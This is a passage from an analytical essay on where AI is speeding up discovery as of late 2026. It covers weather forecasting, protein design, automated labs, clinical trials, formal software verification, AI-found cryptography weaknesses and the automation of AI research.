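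He also proposes three quick checks for any candidate theory. It should give the right entropy for black holes by counting their possible internal states, make predictions that don't depend on how we label points in spacetime, and reduce to Einstein's theory at large scales. He thinks Chandrasekaran's paper passes none of them. For instance, it takes independence from labels as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies all its axioms.

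These checks can rule out a theory but can't confirm one, since several incompatible theories might pass all three. An experiment could decide between them, but Ren notes that the machines needed to observe quantum effects of gravity are far beyond current technology. Oppenheim complains that physics has nothing like Lean. Even if it did, a proof assistant could confirm only that a theory's conclusions follow from its axioms. Quantum gravity is therefore very different from mathematics on these measures, although papers in both fields are full of equations.

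Physicists also have more to read. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted listings on arXiv, the main repository for new papers in physics and mathematics. Between January and August 2026, physics listings were 16.5% higher than a year earlier, and mathematics listings were 33.5% higher. Some papers were counted more than once, and more papers need not mean more discoveries.

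### Weather forecasting

AI has advanced quickly in weather forecasting, even though nobody can prove that a forecast is right. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), compared DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted the paths of storms better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

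Checking a three-day weather forecast requires almost nothing extra, because weather services measure the weather anyway. Developers can also avoid the three-day wait by giving a model the conditions on some day in 2004 and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Forty years of hourly records contain about 350,000 such starting points, though neighbouring hours are too similar to count as separate tests.

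This works because the records are consistent. Weather services have exchanged measurements in common formats for generations. Forecasting centres have combined decades of these measurements with physical simulations to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere hour by hour, including in places where nobody took a measurement. The goal is also clear: a forecast is better if it puts the storm closer to where it went. The records are less complete near the centre of a hurricane, which may be part of the reason the model had no clear advantage in predicting strength.

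### Protein structure and protein design

AlphaFold succeeded for similar reasons. Researchers once had to work out each protein's structure in the laboratory, for example by firing X-rays at protein crystals, and this could take months or years. Since 1971 they have deposited the results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 structures by 2020.

They also had an agreed score. Every two years since 1994, the organizers of a contest called CASP have asked teams to predict structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. The main score is

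GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of the protein's amino acids whose predicted position is within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the measured one, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If these percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84.

The data and the score were not enough by themselves. The contest had run for more than 20 years before AlphaFold. On the hardest proteins, the first version had a median score of just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 two years later. The archive had not grown nearly enough to explain the difference. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, attributes the improvement to changes in the neural network's design, including mechanisms derived from the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

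A protein design is harder to check than a predicted structure of an existing protein, because the archive can't contain the right answer for a protein nobody has made. Somebody has to make it and test it. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. For each of five targets, laboratory tests found evidence that some designs bound to it. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the general-purpose models did not produce these results alone.

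About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). That would be a poor success rate for proofs, but laboratories can test many proteins at once. If each design succeeds independently, a batch of 20 has about a 90% chance of containing at least one that binds (1 − 0.89²⁰). However, a protein that binds to its target in a dish may still be useless or harmful in a patient.

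### Materials and automated laboratories

Materials scientists can often say in advance what they want, such as a certain stiffness. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, trained an AI system to propose crystals with chosen properties. They made one designed for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and measured 169. But a useful material also has to be cheap, durable and possible to manufacture in bulk, and nobody can tell that from its crystal structure. Existing data is also incomplete, because researchers mostly publish the recipes that worked.

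Robots can make some of the missing measurements. Jedlička uses the common term "self-driving laboratories" for systems in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the best-known examples, a robot at the University of Liverpool that moved around an ordinary laboratory and ran 688 experiments in eight days. It was searching for a better mixture for producing hydrogen from water with light, and found one six times as active as those it started with.

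A more recent system had much higher throughput. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had chosen experiments for an automated laboratory that tested over 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. The best mixture reduced the cost of producing a protein by about 40%. Each experiment was short, and its result could be scored unambiguously by cost per gram.

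The A-Lab in Berkeley had more trouble checking its results. Its robots mix and heat powders, then use X-rays to identify the product, and its software tries another recipe if the first one fails. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, or about seven hours per target. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds in which some of the atoms were mixed at random, whereas each kind of atom had its own place in the predicted crystals.

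Although the robots worked as intended, the automatic reading of the X-ray patterns was not reliable enough. People can misread the patterns too, but an automated laboratory makes such mistakes faster, and a wrong result can then affect which experiments the software chooses next.

Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect AI to take over large-scale exploration and the running of experiments, while people still frame the problems and make critical judgments. That would remove many delays between experiments, such as nights, weekends and the time someone takes to read the last result, but it would not make living things grow faster. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, so a laboratory can follow 72 generations in a day. Mice need about ten weeks per generation, so ten generations take about two years. A study of ageing in mice can take longer still, because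 a healthy mouse lives for two or three years.

### Medicine and clinical trials

Of these fields, medicine is the furthest from mathematics, but some medical tasks are easy to check. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which Microsoft's system MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It was right in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

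This is an impressive result about diagnosis, and such a system could help many patients, but it isn't medical discovery. The system had to recognize diseases that doctors had already described, someone already knew the right diagnosis in every case, and the simulation could return test results immediately. To discover what causes a disease, or how to cure it, researchers have to find something that isn't in anyone's records.

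Zitnik and colleagues note that laboratories have confirmed findings from several "AI scientist" systems, although evidence that such systems can then revise their hypotheses is still often anecdotal. At least one drug from AI-led research has also shown promise in patients. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial of 71 people with a disease that scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out had risen by an average of 98 millilitres among those who took 60 milligrams of the drug once a day, and had fallen by an average of 20 millilitres among those on a placebo. Each group had only about 18 people, so the result justifies a larger trial but can't show that patients live longer.

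Companies usually test a drug in three phases. They start with a small group to look for dangerous side effects, then look for signs that the drug works and find a suitable dose, and finally compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. If AI could double the success rate, companies would need to test half as many drugs for each one approved, but each successful drug would still spend as long in trials as before.

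The time a disease takes to develop is harder to get around. Suppose 2% of a high-risk group develop a disease each year, and a new drug halves that. In a trial with 1,000 people on the drug and 1,000 on a placebo, about 10 people on the drug and 20 on the placebo would develop the disease in the first year, a difference that could still be luck. After three years the totals would be about 30 and 60, a difference that is almost certainly not luck. A trial three times as large would produce the same number of cases in one year, but only if the drug works straight away. If the drug prevents damage that builds up for a decade before anyone feels ill, a bigger trial won't give an answer much sooner.

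Researchers can look for an earlier sign, such as a change in the blood, but a quick check may measure the wrong thing. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known risk factor for sudden death. An AI that optimized for a steady heartbeat would have chosen the same drugs, but a large trial that counted deaths found that more people died on them than on the placebo.

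### Two routes to early progress

The table compares the fields, with figures where good ones exist. The figures don't all measure the same thing. For example, the cost for medicine covers a whole approved drug rather than one test.

| Problem | Time to check | Cost to check | How well data describe the object | Can people specify a good result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs in mathematics and computer science | Days for the Riemann proof, less for most | Mostly computer time | Completely | Yes, once someone has chosen the question |
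| Calculations in physics | About a week for one of the nine-loop methods | $1,000–2,000 per method | Completely, within the theory | Yes |
| Weather forecasts | Three days for a three-day forecast, or no wait with past weather | Little, since services measure the weather anyway | Well, with gaps | Yes |
| Protein structures | No wait for known structures, often months for new ones | Almost nothing for known structures | Well for shape, less well for movement | Yes |
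| Protein designs | Often days or weeks | One success per nine or so designs tested | Partly | Binding yes, medical use only partly |
| New materials | About 7 hours per target in the A-Lab, decades to reach industry | No good general figure | Well for perfect crystals, poorly for real ones | Partly |
| New medicines | About a decade of trials | $2.6 billion per drug, by one estimate | Poorly | Yes for survival, but slowly |
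| Theories of quantum gravity | Unknown | Beyond current technology | Hardly at all | Only partly |

Quantum gravity ranks at the bottom, although the rest of theoretical physics ranks near the top. The way people would check an answer to a problem is therefore a better guide to its rank than the field it belongs to.

AI has made early progress in at least two kinds of field. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, a computer can check a new answer exactly, even if nobody has seen one like it. Weather forecasting and protein structure have no such check, but researchers had spent decades recording answers in a standard form, so developers could score a model's predictions against them.

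The second route works best for questions similar to those already answered in the archive. A model trained on decades of weather records can forecast tomorrow's weather, but those records can't show whether a new theory of gravity is true. Having a lot of data isn't enough either. Hospitals hold an enormous number of records, but these are kept in different ways and mostly show correlations. Researchers who want to follow AlphaFold in other fields may therefore need to spend years collecting data first, though automated laboratories could shorten this.

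Protein design may be the start of a third route, in which AI makes fairly good guesses and laboratories test many of them at once. This route requires quick, cheap and reliable physical tests, which most of medicine lacks, but it doesn't require an exact check or an archive of right answers.

### METR's comparison of discovery rates

The four measures predict where AI should speed up discovery. In its August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR checked public records of three kinds of discovery for a change in pace around January 2026. The rate had risen sharply for security vulnerabilities in software and somewhat for mathematics, but had not clearly risen for optimization, which means making algorithms faster or better.

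The developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026, about eight times the rate. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August, about 11 times the rate. Microsoft's rate rose 2.5-fold. Finding vulnerabilities does well on the measures above because an AI can often confirm one by attacking a copy of the program.

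Counting the discoveries may overstate their importance. Serious vulnerabilities generally increased less than minor ones. One security company found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45% in half a year, but the number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10%, though attackers may not have caught up yet. It is also unclear how much of the increase is due to AI. Microsoft credits AI in only 1.3% of its entries for 2026, but many finders may not say what tools they used.

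METR had too few solved problems in mathematics to measure a rate well. On its shorter lists of famous problems, it found three that AI had helped to solve in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge and Claude disproved with a counterexample. The number of new combinatorics papers doubled between January and July, but METR did not treat that as a measure of discovery. OpenAI's October release and the Riemann proof came later, so METR's cautious conclusion about mathematics is now out of date.

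The result for optimization is the most surprising. METR followed seven long-running efforts, including a chess program, a competition to compress text and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Most have a clear score that a computer can calculate. AI had set some records. The company Hiverge, for example, used it to cut the time for training an image classifier by about 23% from the previous best of 2.59 seconds. But progress did not change pace in any of the seven as it had in the other two areas. The chess program had been improving by around 50 rating points a year since 2013, and METR could not attribute any of that gain to AI.

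METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle" and offers several possible explanations. People have spent a lot of money using AI to search for vulnerabilities, and perhaps much less on these contests. Optimization may also be harder for language models than for people. METR warns that AI agents collected and analysed the data, and that mistakes probably remain.

Another possible reason is that people had already taken advantage of the quick checks. The chess program's developers have tested their changes over huge numbers of automatic games for more than a decade, so they had probably found most of the easy improvements before AI was applied. Greenblatt's agents also made little progress on a task that experts had already optimized, which would fit this explanation. If so, a clear score helps AI most on problems where people have not yet searched thoroughly for improvements.

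Optimization may also have sped up in unpublished work. METR's records include only public discoveries, and AI companies have good reason to keep faster training methods secret. Google DeepMind did announce in 2025 that its system AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

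## How automated mathematics could speed up other sciences and engineering

Automated mathematics can help other fields where their work depends on proofs, derivations or methods of calculation. It could help engineers prove that software works, cryptographers test the problems on which encryption relies, programmers get faster algorithms, and scientists derive and check the equations in their models. By early December 2026, AI mathematics had clearly changed practice only in software and encryption, and the change in encryption was mostly a hurried response to bad news.

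### Proving that software is correct

A proof about a program can cover every possible input, while even thorough testing covers only a tiny share of them. Fuzzing tools, for example, run a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and look for crashes. But an input of just 20 bytes can take about 10⁴⁸ values, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 10³¹ years.

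Such proofs used to take too much work for almost all software. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Researchers spent about 20 person-years proving that its roughly 10,000 lines of C code meet their specification. They finished in 2009, and the developers report that in more than 15 years nobody has found the verified code departing from that specification.

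In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specializes in this kind of proof, announced a much larger project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs use. All of them were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes important open-source software. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), more than ten times the length of the Riemann proof.

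The project turned fuzz tests into theorems. Each test is a small program that passes its input to part of a library. Claude had to prove that the program would finish normally on any input, without crashing, misusing memory or failing a check that programmers had written into the code. If a bug made this false, no proof could exist, so Claude had to find and fix the bug first. Some of the bugs had gone undetected for years despite the fuzzing.

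According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 tests, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V chips. They don't cover library code that the tests never reach, and most personal computers and servers use other chips. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) described a proof about a complete program for x86, the most common family of chips in those machines. The security company Zellic believes it is the first published proof of its kind. AI models produced it with expert guidance, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last long.

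The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years makes the new project look a little better than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel behaves correctly, whereas Claude's proofs show only that the test programs don't fail in certain ways. An image library could pass even if it turned every photograph into a blank rectangle. But attackers often exploit memory errors to take over computers, so ruling them out is very useful, and nobody would have done it for 123 libraries if it took anything like the effort seL4 did.

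An earlier project, *lf-lean* from the company Theorem, gives a better idea of the labour that AI can save. AI models translated the 1,276 statements in a standard textbook into Lean and proved that the translations were faithful. They managed 97% alone. People spent about two days on six very hard statements, and the models then finished the rest. By the company's own estimate, the whole task would have taken people nearly three person-years, though a textbook is much tidier than most software.

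As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work lies in deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells help with these, but others have had the same experience. When the company Succinct used Claude to verify a cryptographic protocol, people did most of their work on the statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* adds that someone may have to read a thousand lines of Lean for a protocol, though this was still much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

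The developers of seL4 still test verified code, partly to make sure that the specification describes what they intended. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) thinks AI has made formal verification mainstream, but isn't reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean very different things and such systems can still have bugs.

### Testing the mathematics behind encryption

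Public-key encryption lets two people exchange secrets even if they have never met. It relies on mathematical problems that seem too hard for an eavesdropper to solve, but nobody has proved that they are. Cryptographers trust these problems because experts have tried for years to find a fast way to solve them and failed. An AI better at mathematics than those experts could find one and undermine the encryption. If it tried and failed, cryptographers would have more reason to trust the system.

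Large quantum computers, which don't exist yet, could break the public-key systems that most people use today. The main replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal Claude model found. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three support the security of lattice-based systems. The fourth describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack lattices with extra algebraic structure, which the current US standards use for efficiency.

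Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that breaking the current standards with the new attack would take vastly more computation than with older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. But the attack shows that if designers scaled the schemes up to larger keys in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether this will make the standards any easier to break.

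CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the systems they replace. It also recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can replace one scheme quickly.

Claude found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. But outsiders can learn from a failed search only if they know how thorough it was. The group therefore asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood attack, and how much effort they put into each.

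A second, more worrying disclosure followed on 2 December, when the NSA, which protects the US government's most sensitive communications, issued a joint statement with two other government bodies. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The next day NIST (2026), which sets the US encryption standards, said it had assessed Anthropic's published results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged other organizations to speed up their move too, starting with high-risk systems.

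*An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI clarified on 5 December that the NSA was responding to separate weaknesses their researchers had found, not to the lattice papers, as many people had assumed. There was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in practice. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) notes that the companies did not say which algorithms were affected or what an attack would cost.

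Companies still responded quickly. According to BagheeraAltered, Anthropic and OpenAI intend to switch their systems to quantum-resistant encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, moved its target from 2029 to 2027. This may be the fastest effect that AI mathematics has had on the outside world, but the money spent only maintains the security people thought they already had.

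Automated mathematics could also do harm. An AI may take weeks to find a weakness in an encryption method, while replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and a group that finds a weakness may not report it. Someone can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, so better encryption adopted in 2027 will not protect messages recorded in 2026.

Governments may respond by restricting the research. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made AI companies stop work on cryptography and has proposed rules for resuming it. Soghoian considers this unwise and doubts that it would work. Restrictions would make it harder for careless or malicious people to use the best models, but they would also limit people who look for weaknesses to fix them. Which effect is larger probably depends on how soon other groups have equally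 capable models.

### Faster algorithms and realistic sizes

Computer scientists usually compare algorithms by how the number of steps grows with the size n of the problem. An algorithm that is faster for large enough n may still be slower at every size that comes up in practice. Suppose an old method takes 10n² steps and a new one takes 10¹²n^1.9. The new method's step count grows more slowly, but it becomes the smaller of the two only when n exceeds 10¹¹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

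OpenAI's October release includes an extreme example of a mathematical advance with little immediate practical use. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and engineers use it for sound, images and medical scans. Since the 1960s the standard algorithm has taken about n log n steps. Aaronson gives the new running time as roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999, though the number of 9s is approximate. With that exponent, even if each step takes as long as before, the new method would save less than one part in a trillion on a signal with a trillion points. To halve the running time, the number of points would have to be so large that its digit count would itself be about three trillion digits long. Aaronson does not expect anyone to use the method soon.

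Larger theoretical improvements can also bring little practical benefit. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables of numbers with seven multiplications instead of eight. If we use his method each time we halve tables with 1,024 rows, ten times in all, we need only about 26% as many multiplications, since (7/8)¹⁰ is 0.26. But the method adds other operations and moves data around awkwardly. *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?* (Weinstein, May 2026) noted that methods of this kind still struggle to beat ordinary ones in everyday computing. A small gain can be worth having if a calculation runs often enough, as with AlphaEvolve's saving in the training of Gemini, but the method has to improve performance at the problem sizes people use.

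A result may also matter more to other theorists than to engineers. Late in October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions. Aaronson reports in *My Christmas gift* that the model's algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. For a million variables, that number has about 100,000 digits. Engineers already solve many practical problems of that size with programs that exploit regularities in the problems, so the new algorithm doesn't help them. But by the end of November, according to CIRG, there were attacks on structured lattices that built on the result, though they are only slightly faster than exponential ones.

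Some theorems show that a faster algorithm doesn't exist. In November, a startup used a Claude model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The result rules out a class of quantum speed-ups that most experts had not believed in, and Aaronson stressed that it changes nothing about how people build quantum computers. Such theorems can save researchers years of searching for an algorithm that doesn't exist, but they don't give anyone a product to sell.

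### Checking the mathematics inside scientific models

Scientists can use Lean to check whether a prediction follows from a model, although Oppenheim complained that physics has nothing like Lean. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) proposes a procedure in which an AI agent writes down a mathematical model and all the assumptions it needs, then derives an answer in Lean, which rejects any step that doesn't follow. A scientist reads the assumptions and the conclusion, but not the proof, and either accepts them or asks the agent to revise its work.

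One of their test problems asks how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C. A simple model assumes that the coffee loses heat at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature T and the room's temperature R:

dT/dt = −k(T − R)

where k depends on the cup. It follows that the time is

t = (1/k) ln((90 − R)/(60 − R))

If the room is at 20 °C and k is 0.03 per minute, t is about 19 minutes. Lean can check the derivation and the arithmetic, but someone has to use a thermometer to find out whether coffee really cools this way. An open cup also loses heat through evaporation, which is strongest when the coffee is hottest, so this model could easily be wrong by several minutes.

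In statistics, it is easier to miss an important assumption. In another test problem, someone has taken ten black balls from a box of 50, and the task is to find the probability that the next ball is black. In similar boxes, 75% of the balls are black on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the person drew at random, the ten black balls are evidence that this box started with more black balls than most, and with a common choice of probability distribution (the beta-binomial) the answer is about 82%. If the person instead looked into the box and deliberately picked black balls, the ten are no evidence about the box's original mix. On average it started with 37.5 black balls, so 27.5 of the remaining 40 are black, and the answer is about 69%. Lean would accept a correct derivation of either number.

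Medvedev and colleagues gave four such problems to two agents, one using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other GPT-6.1 Sol, and both solved all four. The final proofs total 2,277 lines. A scientist had to read 292 of them, about an eighth, but often had to read more than one version. In the hardest case, estimating the fish population of a lake, Claude submitted its work to Lean 43 times and to the scientist six times.

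These are toy problems, and a good student could check most of the reasoning without Lean. The procedure would be more useful for a long derivation that no one has time to read. Medvedev and colleagues think that re-checking results now limits AI-assisted research more than producing them does, which fits with many scientists spending much of the time AI saves them on checking its work. But real science also relies on many more unstated conventions than a problem about a box of balls. Medvedev and colleagues give the example of a gym, where 40 plus 40 can equal 100 because the bar weighs 20.

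A deeper limit is that Lean works from assumptions to conclusions, whereas scientists often start with observations and look for a theory that would explain them. The observations almost never imply the theory. Newton's theory of gravity predicted the planets' motions almost perfectly for two centuries, but no number of correct predictions could have proved it, and Einstein's theory eventually replaced it. Lean can prove that a theory makes a certain prediction, or that the data make the theory probable under certain assumptions about probability, but people still have to decide whether to believe the assumptions.

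Better derivations would not speed up most laboratory sciences by much. If mathematics takes 5% of a project's time, doing it instantly would shorten the project by only 5%. The benefit would be larger if the new mathematics let researchers skip an experiment or think of one that nobody had considered. King points out that robot scientists already build heavily on earlier work on automated mathematics, including methods for representing knowledge formally and searching through possible deductions.

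### How long a theorem takes to become useful

Aaronson was impatient with people who put too much weight on the lack of immediate uses for OpenAI's October results. He thinks they misunderstand how mathematics advances and how it eventually benefits other sciences and technology.

The KLM theorem, published in 2001, is a good example of mathematics leading to engineering. The main obstacle to building a quantum computer out of light had been getting pairs of photons to interact, and the theorem showed how to build one without that interaction. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson describes the startup PsiQuantum, valued at $6 billion, and its competitor Xanadu as companies that "grew out of a theorem". But it is easy to pick a successful theorem in hindsight, and PsiQuantum was still trying to build its million-qubit machine more than 20 years after the theorem was published.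 If AI's theorems take as long to become useful, a lack of applications after a few months is only weak evidence that they won't have any.

Applications will also have to wait for someone to understand the proofs, which is one reason Aaronson wants to keep human understanding at the centre of the work. Understanding a proof can take a lot of effort. One of the 372 results in the October release was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, unless P equals NP, the best known efficient methods of finding approximate answers to many optimization problems can't be improved. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She then spent several weeks on little besides the AI's proof, with help from other leading experts and from GPT-6 Astra. In early November she lectured on the proof for three hours without getting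 to the last main part of the argument. She also found ingredients in it that may interest people working on other problems.

Proofs that nobody understands should help software first, and may do little for the sciences until people or AI systems can extract their ideas. A company that wants to know whether its software can crash needs only a correct proof, so Claude's 180 million lines are useful even though no one will ever read them. But a physicist who wants to adapt a trick from a proof has to understand it.

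### Would very cheap mathematics create new uses?

A reader who replied to *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argued that we can't predict the effects of cheap mathematics from how people use mathematics now. The reader compared this to the Jevons effect: the economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. The reader didn't know of an example, but suggested that some industries may build and test things only because this costs less than paying a mathematician for ten years. If mathematics were nearly free, they could go through dozens of designs a day for about $1,000, instead of spending six months and $50,000 on a single prototype.

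Protein design isn't a very good example of automated mathematics speeding up another science, because AI learned to predict protein structures from measurements rather than deriving them from axioms. Laboratories also still have to test the designs, and most of OpenAI's designs failed to bind.

In 1994 Intel discovered that its Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers incorrectly, and replacing the chips cost it $475 million. There are about 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, so no company can test a divider on all of them. Intel later used formal proofs to check its arithmetic circuits. The proofs were expensive, but another faulty chip would have cost far more.

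Parts of the software industry have made the same change. The undated web page *Case Studies* reports that Airbus uses CompCert, a compiler proved to translate programs correctly, for safety-critical aircraft software. The page also describes Amazon's Cedar, which controls who may access what in a computer system. Its developers use Lean, and the system handles over a billion automated-reasoning checks a day. In these cases too, mistakes were serious enough to justify the effort of a proof.

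AI extends this to software for which it would have been too expensive. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected cheaper proofs to lead people to verify much more software, and thought that AI would also increase the need for verification, since someone has to check the code it writes. The work on the 123 libraries fits this prediction closely, since Claude used proofs to replace some of the trial and error their developers had relied on. It's too early to say whether ordinary software companies will do the same, especially if they have to write careful specifications first.

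Unlike most products, chips and software have designs that are already formal objects, so a proof about the design establishes nearly everything about how the product will behave, apart from physical faults. Engineers have had the equations for air flow since the 19th century, but they use simulations and wind tunnels to design aircraft wings because they can't solve the equations exactly for a real wing. They can't calculate a wing's drag from a proof that some carefully constructed flow develops a singularity.

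Automated mathematics might still help with such problems, for example by producing simulations with guaranteed limits on their errors. Another reader of Hilton's post hoped that automation could make the equations for the hot plasma in a fusion reactor easier to solve. This is plausible, and it could save designers from building some bad reactors, but they would still have to build a reactor to find out how its walls stand up to years of heat and radiation.

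## How far AI research has been automated, and what mathematics adds to it

If AI systems took over AI research, the gaps between the other sciences could shrink quickly. A field that trails mathematics by four years at today's pace of AI progress would trail by two years if AI research went twice as fast, and by about five months if it went ten times as fast. Delays that don't depend on AI, such as clinical trials, would stay the same. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, many years of progress happen within months once AI agents can do AI research.

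People disagree about how well an AI that can do AI research would do in other fields. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop on automated AI research, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Some participants found it self-evident that an AI able to do AI research would succeed at much else. Others thought that companies would first have to collect a lot of data from each new field. The answer depends partly on sample efficiency, meaning how few examples an AI needs to learn a new task. It also depends on how often scientists have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

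### Writing code

AI research includes writing code, optimizing systems, running experiments, choosing ideas and interpreting results. Of these, AI has automated coding the most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

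OpenAI's researchers have changed their habits just as much. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in the company's research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the people worked. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth over $7,000. These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, and an hour of agent work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of human work.

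Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about research. Suppose each project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and coding used to take half of researchers' time. Even if coding became instantaneous, researchers could finish only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. To write eight times as much, they must either have spent at least seven-eighths of their time coding before or now use more code for each project. In every model Kwa tried, a researcher's output more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

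One reader of Kwa's post, who works on products, described how a team can produce much more code without a matching increase in results. The reader's team could test more ideas, and more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before.

### More code than results

Two studies of programmers outside the leading laboratories show a similar gap. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which suggests that the extra code worked. But managers had asked for more changes, so developers may have split their work into smaller pieces or taken on less important tasks.

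MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of that extra activity may have made the releases better, but the economists found no matching rise in downloads.

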